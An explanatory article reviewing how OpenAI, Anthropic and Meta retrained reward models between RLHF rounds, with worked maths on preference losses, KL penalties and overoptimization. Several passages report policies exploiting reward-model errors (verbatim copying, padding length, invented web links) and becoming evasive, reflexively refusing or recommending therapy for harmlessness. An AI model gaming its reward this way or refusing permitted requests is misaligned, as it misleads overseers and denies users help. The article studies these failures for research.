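# Retraining the reward model between rounds of RLHF: what industry technical reports show

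## What does it mean to refresh a reward model, and why might it help?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. People compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores responses to a prompt. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. Researchers first showed the method at scale on video games and simulated robots, and it later became a standard stage in building chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

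A reward model is estimated from a limited number of comparisons, so a policy trained hard enough against it will find responses that score well without being good. Partly for this reason, several developers, including Anthropic and Meta, have trained in rounds. In each round they sample responses from the newest policy, collect new judgments on them, retrain the reward model, and train another policy. Reward model refresh means retraining the reward model on labels for a more recent policy's outputs. The argument for it applies only if the right parts of the process change between rounds.

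### From preference pairs to a trained policy

A labeler sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers mostly ask for choices instead of scores because labelers' scoring standards change over time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried ratings from 1 to 10 in an early version and found that labelers shifted their scale as the policy's output changed during training.

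To turn choices into scores, most of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r the reward. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training the reward model means choosing its weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the pairwise logistic loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

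loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to this loss, while a pair in the wrong order adds roughly the size of the margin. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 3 from one reward model can't be compared with a score of 3 from its successor.

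*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the researchers used every pair in each ranking, which gave them 6 to 36 comparisons. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so these accuracies are better than they sound.

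With a reward model in hand, developers have several ways to improve the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy's weights in small steps toward higher scores. Some restraint is necessary. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment and nothing else, the policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily". The usual restraint is a penalty inside the reward:

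R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy assigns to response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the policy's starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved. This divergence can become large. The two final summarizing policies in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) ended 14 and 18 nats from their starting points (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). At 18 nats, a typical summary from the trained policy is about 66 million (e^18) times as likely as it was before training.

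Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a reward model. For the policy π* that maximizes the penalized reward, π*(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The pairwise loss uses the difference between two responses' rewards, so that term cancels. Developers can therefore put the log ratios into the loss and train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

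Rejection sampling is cruder. The developer draws n responses, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the policy on the winners. Without the fine-tuning this is best-of-n sampling, and a short calculation gives its KL divergence. Let u be the share of the policy's output that scores below a given response. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1; for the best of n draws its density is n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average, over the winners, of log(n·u^(n−1)), which equals log n + (n−1) log u. The average of log u over the winners is −1/n, and so

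KL = log n − (n−1)/n

This comes to 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is close to the true divergence when the n samples rarely repeat, as one would expect with long free-form responses.

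By this formula, best-of-n would need more than three million samples to reach a KL of 14 nats. This does not mean that PPO optimized that much harder. Stiennon and colleagues found that at equal average reward the two methods gave summaries of similar quality, although PPO had moved farther from the starting point. KL is much more useful for comparing runs of one method than for comparing different methods.

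### The argument for refresh

Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality that score is meant to measure stalls or falls. Researchers call the score the proxy reward and the judgment it is meant to predict the gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries written by people. The summaries improved under light optimization. With more optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the score was anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. Later experiments replaced the labelers with a known reward function and found the same rise and fall in the gold reward.

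The reward model is trained on labelers' judgments of responses from an early policy, so it has evidence only about similar responses, the ones that are on-distribution for it. Training then shifts the policy toward unfamiliar responses, which the reward model can score badly wrong. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) attribute this failure to the combination of sparse feedback and a model that must extrapolate from it. Some scores are too low and others too high. Optimization makes the underrated responses rarer and fills the policy's output with the most overrated ones.

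Developers can find these mistakes by sampling from the trained policy and sending the responses to labelers, because the policy tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates. After retraining, those responses lose their inflated scores, and the next policy is no longer rewarded for producing them. Ziegler and colleagues made the core of this argument in 2019, writing that a reward model fitted to the original policy's samples faces a large distributional shift once the policy has changed, and that labeling samples from the current policy can prevent it. The KL penalty addresses the same problem by holding the policy near the region where the reward model is reliable, which gives up any improvement beyond that region. Refreshing the reward model instead moves the reliable region to follow the policy.

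### A worked example

Suppose an answer has two properties, accuracy a and length l, and its true value is a minus 0.5 for each unit of length above 5. The first policy writes short answers whose accuracy rises with length, for example from (a = 2, l = 2) to (a = 8, l = 5). Comparisons between these answers are therefore consistent with rewarding accuracy, length or both. A reward model fitted to them might learn a + 0.4l, which would correctly order every pair in the training data and held-out pairs from the same policy.

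Optimization then finds the long answers. The last column below gives the scores after labelers have judged some of them.

| Answer | True value | First reward model | After labels on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 8, l = 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| a = 7, l = 10 | 4.5 | 11 | 6.5 |
| a = 8, l = 15 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| a = 7, l = 5 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| a = 8, l = 1 | 8 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The first reward model scores (a = 7, l = 10) at 11 and (a = 8, l = 5) at 10, though their true values are 4.5 and 8. A labeler who sees both picks the shorter answer. The model had assigned that choice a probability of σ(10 − 11), or 27%, so the loss on this pair is 1.31. Gradient descent on this loss lowers the weight on length five times as much as it raises the weight on accuracy, because the answers differ by five units in length and one in accuracy. Once the weight on length drops below 0.2, the model ranks the pair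 correctly. With enough labels, a model flexible enough to treat long answers separately would learn a + 0.4l minus 0.9 for each unit of length above 5. It would then score the shorter answer 3.5 higher, which matches the true gap.

However, refreshing corrects the reward model only for responses similar to the newly labeled ones. The last two rows show that the refreshed model still scores a less accurate answer of length 5 above a more accurate one of length 1, because nobody has yet labeled comparisons of short answers in which the longer one is less accurate. The next policy can therefore earn more reward by padding its answers up to length 5. It also matters which responses the labelers compare. If the trained policy writes only answers of length 10, comparing two of them gives no information about length. Labelers would need to compare one of them with a shorter answer, perhaps from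 an older policy.

Real reward models do have this bias. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. They also found that comparisons between outputs of the same trained policy are hard to judge. Researchers on the project agreed with one another about 65% of the time when comparing two varied samples from one such policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons. Refreshing a reward model relies heavily on labels for these same-policy comparisons.

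### What a round can renew

A round of RLHF may renew the prompts, the responses, the labels, the reward model's weights, the policy's starting point, or any combination of these. Knowing that a developer ran five rounds therefore doesn't tell us which of them changed each time.

New prompts give the reward model evidence on more subjects, even if the policy has not changed. New responses may come from the latest policy, from older ones or from other models. New labels may come from people or from another model, and people's standards can change over time. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including comparisons between their supervised model's summaries and the human-written references in most batches, and watching whether the preference rate drifted. A developer can continue training the old reward model or train a new one. Ziegler and colleagues started each time from the original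 language model with a new output layer and trained it for one pass through all the labels collected so far.

Stiennon and colleagues started PPO from a supervised model each time, so the new policy carried over no behavior learned from the old reward model. A developer who instead continues from the last policy keeps its gains but may also keep its ways of exploiting the old reward model. If the KL penalty then measures distance from this new starting point, small shifts in each round can add up.

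The argument for refresh applies only when new responses from a recent policy are given new labels and the reward model is retrained on those labels. A cheaper procedure, response refresh, collects new responses but keeps the model that judges them fixed. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used it in *RLHF Workflow*. Because they could not afford continuous human labeling, they first trained a preference model on public datasets. In each iteration they drew new responses from the current policies, used the same preference model to choose between them, added the results to the pool and trained again with DPO. They conjecture that such a proxy helps because a reward model usually generalizes better than a policy, and that may well be right.

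But it is a claim about getting more out of a given reward model. Reward model refresh is supposed to make the reward model more accurate, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In every round of the worked example, response refresh would supply long answers and the rule a + 0.4l would score them too high. Fresh sampling could even bring on overoptimization sooner. The usual term "online RLHF" covers both kinds of refresh. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the setting in which developers can collect additional preference data adaptively, and offline RLHF as the setting with a fixed dataset.

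### Early practice, 2017 to 2022

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the modern form of RLHF, already refreshed its reward model during training. People compared clips of one or two seconds from Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time throughout training: the agent acted and learned, people compared clips of its recent behavior, and the reward predictor was fitted to all the comparisons so far. To test whether the continuing labels mattered, the researchers also ran a version that used only comparisons from the beginning of training, with simulated labelers whose choices followed the game's real score. This version did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. This happened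 because the agent was maximizing a predictor that had captured only part of the true reward.

Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, brought the idea to language models. In their online condition, they trained the reward model once before PPO began and 19 more times during the run, using labels for the changing policy's output. In the offline condition, all labels were for the original model's output. Both conditions used 60,000 labels on the summarization tasks, so the amount of data could not explain a difference between them. Few later comparisons are as well controlled. Labelers preferred the online model's summaries of Reddit posts to the offline model's 64% of the time according to the detailed results (the introduction gives 71%), and its summaries of news articles 65% of the time. Online labels brought no gain on two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a descriptive style.

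The summarization result is weaker than those percentages suggest. On the same Reddit posts, the model with 60,000 labels lost to one with 30,000 by 60 to 40, so the noise between runs is about as large as the effect. The refreshed models also became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Labelers preferred these copies to human-written summaries by wide margins, perhaps because copied text is quick to check for accuracy. Refreshing had brought the reward model closer to the labelers' preferences, but those preferences didn't match what the researchers wanted to measure. The pace of online labeling also hurt quality control. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, by freezing the reward model, training a policy, collecting labels on its output, and repeating.

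Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward model, each on all the labels collected to date, from about 10,800 for the first to about 64,700 for the fourth. Roughly half of the labels added for the fourth generation compared two summaries from the same PPO policy, which had been trained against the third. This is refresh in the full sense, and they had observed overoptimization on the third generation. But they also improved the training settings and cleaned the data between generations, and they chose which policies to sample as they went, so comparing the generations cannot isolate what the new labels contributed.

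Ouyang and colleagues write in the InstructGPT paper that collecting comparisons on the current best policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy, "can be iterated continuously". In practice, most of their comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from PPO policies. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that Anthropic was repeating this loop roughly weekly.

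## What did Anthropic's weekly retraining in 2022 show?

Bai and colleagues wanted a chat assistant that was both helpful and harmless, and collected preferences for the two qualities separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, asking for advice, information or help with a text. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that response. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Almost all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters.

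The paper, which calls its reward models preference models, describes the retraining loop and the evidence that led Anthropic to adopt it. In a controlled comparison using equal amounts of data, training with the newer labels worked better than training without them. It is less clear how much of that gain came from a more accurate reward model.

### Five weeks of retraining

Anthropic began with a single model, which it had fine-tuned to behave as if its input always started with sample conversations featuring a good assistant, a method it calls context distillation. Labels on this model's responses make up the base dataset. The researchers trained a reward model on this dataset and used it for rejection sampling, in which the context-distilled model wrote several responses, usually 16, and the crowdworkers saw the one with the highest score. Labels on these responses make up a second dataset,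 and the two datasets together are the "static" data.

In the online phase that followed, the researchers trained the best policy they could with PPO and had crowdworkers talk to it. They mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those reward models. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks.

| Dataset | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
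|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Highest-scoring of several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Successive RLHF policies | 22,000 | none |

Bai and colleagues retrained both the reward model and the policy from scratch each week, so no policy carried over the previous one's learned behavior. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi later compared this approach with others in simulation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025).

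The 22,000 comparisons collected over five weeks average about 4,400 a week, or perhaps 1,100 conversations. The researchers already had 96,000 helpfulness comparisons when the online phase began, so an average week added less than 5% to the pool. Each new reward model was therefore trained mostly on the same labels as its predecessor. With so few new labels, their effect must have come mainly from comparing better responses than most of those in the older data.

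Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's output less varied, and the researchers worried that this would limit the diversity of the new comparisons. Partly for this reason, they deployed several policies at once, from different weeks and different points within a training run, so some comparisons were between an older policy and a newer one. The researchers used these comparisons to track progress and also included them in the training data. A reward model may need such pairs to unlearn an error that all of the newest policy's responses share, as the worked example of long and short answers showed.

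Little else held the policies back. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty seldom lowered a policy's reward by more than 0.1 points. A 0.1-point difference in reward between two responses moves the predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary. Because the penalty was so weak, the outcome depended heavily on how accurate the reward model remained as the policy moved away from its starting point.

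### Signs that the reward model failed at high scores

Two findings on the static data motivated the loop. The first was that reward models became less accurate as the researchers raised the minimum score that both responses in a pair had to meet. On ordinary pairs, however, models trained on helpfulness alone were well calibrated. When their scores implied a 73% preference for one response, workers chose it about 73% of the time. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident.

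Bai and colleagues give three reasons for the fall in accuracy: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. New labels for strong responses would address the shortage of data. But the similarity of scores would lower the accuracy of even a perfect reward model, because people would prefer each of two nearly equal responses about half the time. The fall in accuracy is therefore consistent with the argument for retraining the reward model, but is only weak evidence for it.

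The second finding came from a test that needed no new labels. The researchers split the static data into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained policies against one, the training reward model, and scored them with the other, the held-out reward model. They first subtracted each model's average score on a fixed set of samples to make the scores comparable. The two 52-billion-parameter reward models agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the training reward model gave it higher scores than the held-out one did. The policy had begun to earn reward for features that a reward model trained on other comparisons scored lower.

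The researchers repeated the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained each policy against the largest reward model, and then against a reward model of its own size. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model. A developer could therefore delay the divergence by enlarging the reward model, without collecting new labels.

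In the same runs, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, a relation that many later papers have used. Bai and colleagues explain it by considering a small change δ to the policy. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the starting policy, so it grows in proportion to δ². Reward grows in proportion to δ because nobody had optimized the starting policy for it. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence. The relation describes the reward model's score, so it can continue to hold after people's opinion of the responses stops improving.

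This test could miss some overoptimization. Bai and colleagues caution that the two reward models may share failures, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence against it. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, which means doing worse on held-out data for the same task. Anthropic's test is structured like a check for overfitting, since it exposes errors that depend on which half of the comparisons a reward model was trained on. If crowdworkers consistently favored longer answers, or if neither half contained any very long ones, both reward models would make the same mistake and their scores would rise together.

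Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that Anthropic built both reward models on base models with the same pretraining data, so the test may understate the problem. To measure the effect of pretraining, they trained five language models from scratch at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each into five reward models. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's base helpfulness comparisons. All 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. They then used one reward model to pick the best of n responses and scored the winners with the others. Reward models from the same pretrained model gave these winners higher scores than reward models from a different one. Two reward models from different pretrained models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

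So 150,000 samples is better read as the latest point at which exploitation could have begun, and it may have begun earlier. As Eisenstein and colleagues describe the result, both reward models' scores rose during training and a gap emerged between them, which doesn't show that quality fell. Neither reward model had learned from the trained policy's responses, so the test can't show whether labels on those responses would close the gap. Each also had only half the data, so more labels of any kind might have helped.

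### What the new labels added

Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the data, which the trained policies should be able to produce. They first used the final reward model to check whether the responses had improved. Scores rose from the base data to the rejection-sampling data and again to the online data, with far more responses at the upper end. This is encouraging but partly circular, because the online policies had been trained to score well on the same kind of model.

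The final reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on held-out pairs from the base data, 70% on pairs from rejection sampling, and 67% on online pairs. The researchers took the decline to mean that the choices were getting harder, and were optimistic that online training would outperform rejection sampling in the long run.

These percentages describe one reward model on three sets of pairs, so they can't show that retraining made it more accurate. Showing that would require testing a reward model from before the online phase on the online pairs. If the earlier model scored 62% where its successor scored 67%, the new labels would have raised accuracy by five percentage points. The paper doesn't include this comparison, although Anthropic had everything needed to make it.

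It is also uncertain how high these accuracies could go. On a sample of about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with similar projects. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The researchers suspected that the sample was unusually difficult, because the reward model's accuracy on it was several points lower than usual. Even so, much of what the reward model had to learn each week was the preferences of this particular group of crowdworkers, along with noise in their choices.

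### The equal-data comparison

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online models to policies that Anthropic trained on static data alone. But the two sets of models also differed in ways besides their labels. The online models used about 20% more comparisons. Their reward model could process 2,048 tokens of a conversation instead of 1,024, and PPO went over each batch of samples four times instead of once, which tends to make training more stable.

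The extra data probably mattered least. For helpfulness, the researchers fitted a formula in which accuracy rises by 0.015 times the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 20% more data would add at most about 0.3 percentage points. However, the formula describes accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs. The changes to the training settings could have had a much larger effect.

To remove these differences, Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on the base dataset of about 44,000 comparisons, and a second on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the base, rejection-sampling and online data. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using identical settings and only helpfulness data. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred the policy trained against the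 mixture's reward model.

The paper plots this result in Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess in which the difference between two ratings implies a win rate. Elo uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model, on a different scale:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−ΔElo/400))

An Elo difference of ΔElo gives the same win rate as a reward difference of Δr, which is σ(Δr), when ΔElo = (400 / ln 10) · Δr, or about 174 · Δr. A one-point difference in reward corresponds to 174 Elo points and a win rate of 73%. Two points correspond to 347 Elo points and 88%, and four points to 695 Elo points and 98%.

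With the number of labels fixed, replacing two-thirds of the base comparisons with comparisons between better responses gave a better policy. The experiment shows that the advantage of the newer data doesn't depend on having more of it or on the improved settings. A developer with a limited labeling budget could use this result when choosing which responses to compare.

It is less clear whether the weekly retraining was responsible, because the experiment combines two kinds of newer data. Only a third of the mixture came from RLHF policies. Another third came from rejection sampling, which Anthropic had done in a single step before the weekly cycle began. That step was itself a modest refresh, because the researchers had optimized responses against a reward model, labeled the winners and trained again. But choosing the best of 16 samples moves the output distribution by at most 1.8 nats,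 so it can reveal only the errors that a reward model makes fairly close to the starting policy. A third run, with 22,000 base comparisons and 22,000 from rejection sampling, would have shown whether labels on the RLHF policies added anything.

The experiment didn't vary the number of refreshes either. The online third of the mixture draws on data from the whole online phase, and the researchers trained one reward model and one policy on each dataset, so neither policy came out of a sequence of rounds. The result therefore doesn't show whether five updates helped more than one large batch of labels on the first RLHF policy's outputs would have. Online comparisons also made up 19% of the deployed models' helpfulness data, compared with a third of the experimental mixture.

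Two other differences between the arms could have favored the mixture. First, the researchers took each run's reinforcement learning prompts from its own comparisons and added model-generated ones. The policy in the mixture arm was therefore trained partly on conversations that workers had held with newer models, and these were probably more like the conversations in the final test. This could have improved its results even if its reward model was no more accurate. Second, the crowdworkers changed over the project. Bai and colleagues expected that the workers' quality had improved, which they flag as a complication in judging online training, but they also mention an opposite possibility, that experienced workers drifted toward more esoteric conversations because Anthropic discouraged repetition.

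Each arm had one training run, and the noise between runs in Ziegler and colleagues' work suggests that comparing a single pair of runs can be misleading. Comparing several snapshots makes it less likely that the result depends on one unrepresentative checkpoint, but random variation that affects a whole run can affect all of its snapshots.

Later papers have often interpreted the result more broadly. Dong and colleagues write that Anthropic's project, along with Llama 2, demonstrated that online iterative RLHF can significantly improve performance. That seems fair for helpfulness, if "online" includes everything in the mixture. But the result doesn't show that refreshing the reward model controlled overoptimization. The experiment compared how much workers liked the two policies, and it didn't report whether the second reward model predicted their preferences more accurately. Evidence on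 that has to come from the final models.

### Predicted and actual gains in the final models

Near the end of the project, Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on all the helpfulness and harmlessness data they had, then trained a policy against it. They recorded the policy's average reward on held-out prompts during training and converted the gains into Elo points. They also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots from the run. The workers judged that the policy had improved substantially, but by significantly less than the reward model's scores implied. After about five weeks of weekly updates, the reward model's scores still did not reliably predict the size of the improvement.

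The researchers list two possible reasons besides an inaccurate reward model. First, in training, the policy wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, while in the live tests, one of the two models under comparison had written each of the assistant's earlier turns. Second, differences in preference scores may not add up. Suppose response A scores two points above B, and B two points above C, and both gaps correctly predict an 88% win rate. The scores then imply that A beats C 98% of the time, but the real figure may be lower. Over a long training run, many small gains in score can each be accurate and still add up to an exaggerated total.

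To separate these causes, the researchers calculated the policy's progress in four ways. Each row of the table changes one thing from the row above it.

| Measurement | Conversations | Basis of the Elo estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out training prompts | Average reward |
| Average reward in live tests | Crowdworkers' test conversations | Average reward |
| Reward model's choices | Crowdworkers' test conversations | Which response the reward model scores higher |
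| Crowdworkers' choices | Crowdworkers' test conversations | Which response the worker chose |

Using held-out prompts instead of live conversations accounts for a significant part of the overestimate. Replacing average scores with the reward model's choices between pairs made little difference, which suggests that the failure of scores to add up was a minor problem. The rest of the overestimate comes from the gap between the reward model's choices and the workers' choices on the same pairs of responses.

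Even this remainder isn't purely the reward model's error, because people's choices contain random noise that the reward model's scores lack. If every response from one snapshot were exactly one point better than its rival, a perfect reward model would score it higher every time, while people would choose it 73% of the time. An Elo score based on the model's comparisons would then be too high even though its scores were correct.

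However, the shift between prompts and live conversations doesn't rule out reward model errors as a cause of the rest. The policy earned less reward in live conversations than on the held-out prompts. Live conversations may be harder, so that the policy did worse there, or the policy may have learned to exploit errors that the reward model makes mainly on conversations like those in training. Labels on the responses to the held-out prompts would have distinguished these explanations, but the decomposition includes people's judgments only for the live conversations.

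The most serious limitation for judging the effect of retraining is that the researchers analyzed only the online models in this way. Without the same four measurements for a policy trained on static data, it is unclear whether the weekly labels narrowed the gap, left it unchanged or failed to stop it from growing as the policies became stronger. Some gap was also to be expected because a reward model learns from earlier policies, not from the policy about to train against it. The last policy in any sequence can therefore find errors that no labeler has yet corrected. In simulation, Wolf and colleagues still found a little overoptimization after four iterations.

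A comparison with human writers supports the same conclusion. Anthropic hired professional writers to produce exemplary conversations, then had its online models answer the same prompts. For each prompt, it took 17 responses and kept the one with the median score from the online reward model. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's answers to the writers' 56% of the time, and the helpfulness-only model's answers 51% of the time. The reward model also tended to score the models' answers above the writers', but Bai and colleagues warn that this may largely be because the models overfit to the reward model. They also thought many of the writers' prompts were too easy to be a fair test of an assistant.

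Retraining could not fix some errors because they were in the labels. Anthropic told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A reward model that predicted their preferences perfectly would reward invented links, and retraining it on new labels from the same workers would teach it to do so more consistently.

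### Over-optimizing for harmlessness

The clearest case of overoptimization in the paper concerns harmlessness, for which Anthropic never collected online data. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. They might recommend therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness while under-optimizing for helpfulness.

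They supported this diagnosis by comparing the scores of the policy's responses with those of the responses in the reward model's training data. On helpfulness prompts, the policy's average score fell well within the range of the training data. On red-teaming prompts, it lay in the upper tail, where the reward model had few examples. The online phase had addressed this same shortage of high-scoring data for helpfulness.

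The refreshed objective held up and the neglected one failed, but the two differed in too many other ways for this to count as a natural experiment. A policy can score well on red-teaming prompts by recognizing a harmful request and declining to answer, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. The workers also chose the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. After the first turn, the data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but almost none of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request, such as explaining the objection and trying to talk the user out of the plan.

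The researchers considered collecting more harmlessness data to fill the upper tail, but saw that it might not help. If refusing counts as the least harmful response, a policy that always refuses has no room to improve. Under the same instructions, workers collecting new data would mostly have compared one refusal with another. Anthropic partly addressed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which changed the policy's training but not the reward model. Bai and colleagues planned to have workers choose the best response instead of the worst in future data collection.

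Eight months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) blamed the labels more directly in *Constitutional AI*, writing that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. For new tests, they told workers to prefer the thoughtful response when two were equally harmless. The reward model for their helpful and harmless policy was still trained on the older comparisons. During training, the policy's harmlessness Elo eventually declined, and they suspected that the policy was becoming increasingly evasive. The reward model now scored harmlessness differently from the human judges, so optimizing for its scores had begun to lower their ratings. New labels would have fixed this only if workers had given them under the new instructions.

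The researchers' solution was to stop using human labels for harmlessness. A language model compared pairs of responses according to a short list of written principles, and the researchers trained the reward model on those comparisons and on human labels for helpfulness. The resulting policies were almost never evasive, but when overtrained, they too became harsh or fell back on stock phrases, telling people who had sent red-teaming prompts "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

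## What did Meta report over the five versions of Llama 2-Chat?

Anthropic's weekly labels were a small addition to a large existing dataset. A year later, Meta collected far more preference data of its own, nearly all of it while the policy was changing. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta turned a pretrained language model into Llama 2-Chat, an assistant released with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Over 14 weekly batches, Meta gathered 1.4 million human comparisons. It retrained its reward models as the data came in and trained five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

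The policies improved, and Meta saw no sign of overoptimization. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it. They may be right, but they did not test this, and the amount of data grew so quickly that its effect is hard to separate from that of fresh labels.

### Fourteen batches and five policies

Meta first fine-tuned the base model on 27,540 example responses. Annotators then wrote prompts, chose between two responses to each, and rated the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". To keep the responses varied, Meta drew them from two model variants and changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. It also had each new version and its predecessor answer the same new prompts. This showed whether the new version had regressed and supplied comparisons between the two for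 training the reward models.

Annotators judged helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines, and Meta trained a reward model for each. The two models often gave conflicting scores. For example, a clear explanation of how people set up Ponzi schemes scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. During PPO, Meta used the safety score as the reward if the prompt had a safety tag or the response scored below 0.15 for safety. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. Meta's weekly data covered both helpfulness and safety, whereas Anthropic never collected online labels for harmlessness.

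Meta also changed the pairwise loss to use the annotators' ratings:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

The margin m is larger for pairs with a clearer winner. In the stronger of two settings that Meta tried, m was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the preferred response was rated significantly better and its score is 3 points higher, the loss is 0.69, compared with 0.05 without the margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The margin raised average accuracy on helpfulness from 62.5% to about 63%. However, the Bradley–Terry formula no longer converts a gap in scores into a win rate. Touvron and colleagues found that the scores tended to split into two extreme groups, and they warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes.

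Up to V4, Meta trained its policies only by rejection sampling, drawing responses from the latest 70-billion-parameter policy and scoring them with its best available reward model. It trained the smaller policies on the large policy's highest-scoring responses. After V4, Meta also applied PPO to the rejection-sampling checkpoint.

Each version started again from the base model but learned from the previous version's responses. A habit that V2 had picked up from a flawed reward model could therefore pass to V3 through the training data, unless the newer reward model scored it lower. Anthropic's weekly policies also started from scratch, but they did not learn from the previous policy's responses in this way.

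### Did the reward models lose accuracy on new policies?

Meta said it collected new comparisons before each tuning iteration because reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new policy's outputs. Meta didn't report how far accuracy fell or how much each update restored, and the only work it cited for the claim studied a different kind of model.

That work, *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020), concerns generative adversarial networks, in which a generator writes text and a discriminator learns to tell it from human writing. The discriminator acts like a reward model because its judgment is the generator's reward. Thomas Scialom, who led the work on Llama 2, described his earlier research as RLHF with a synthetic discriminator in place of the human in an interview for Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4*.

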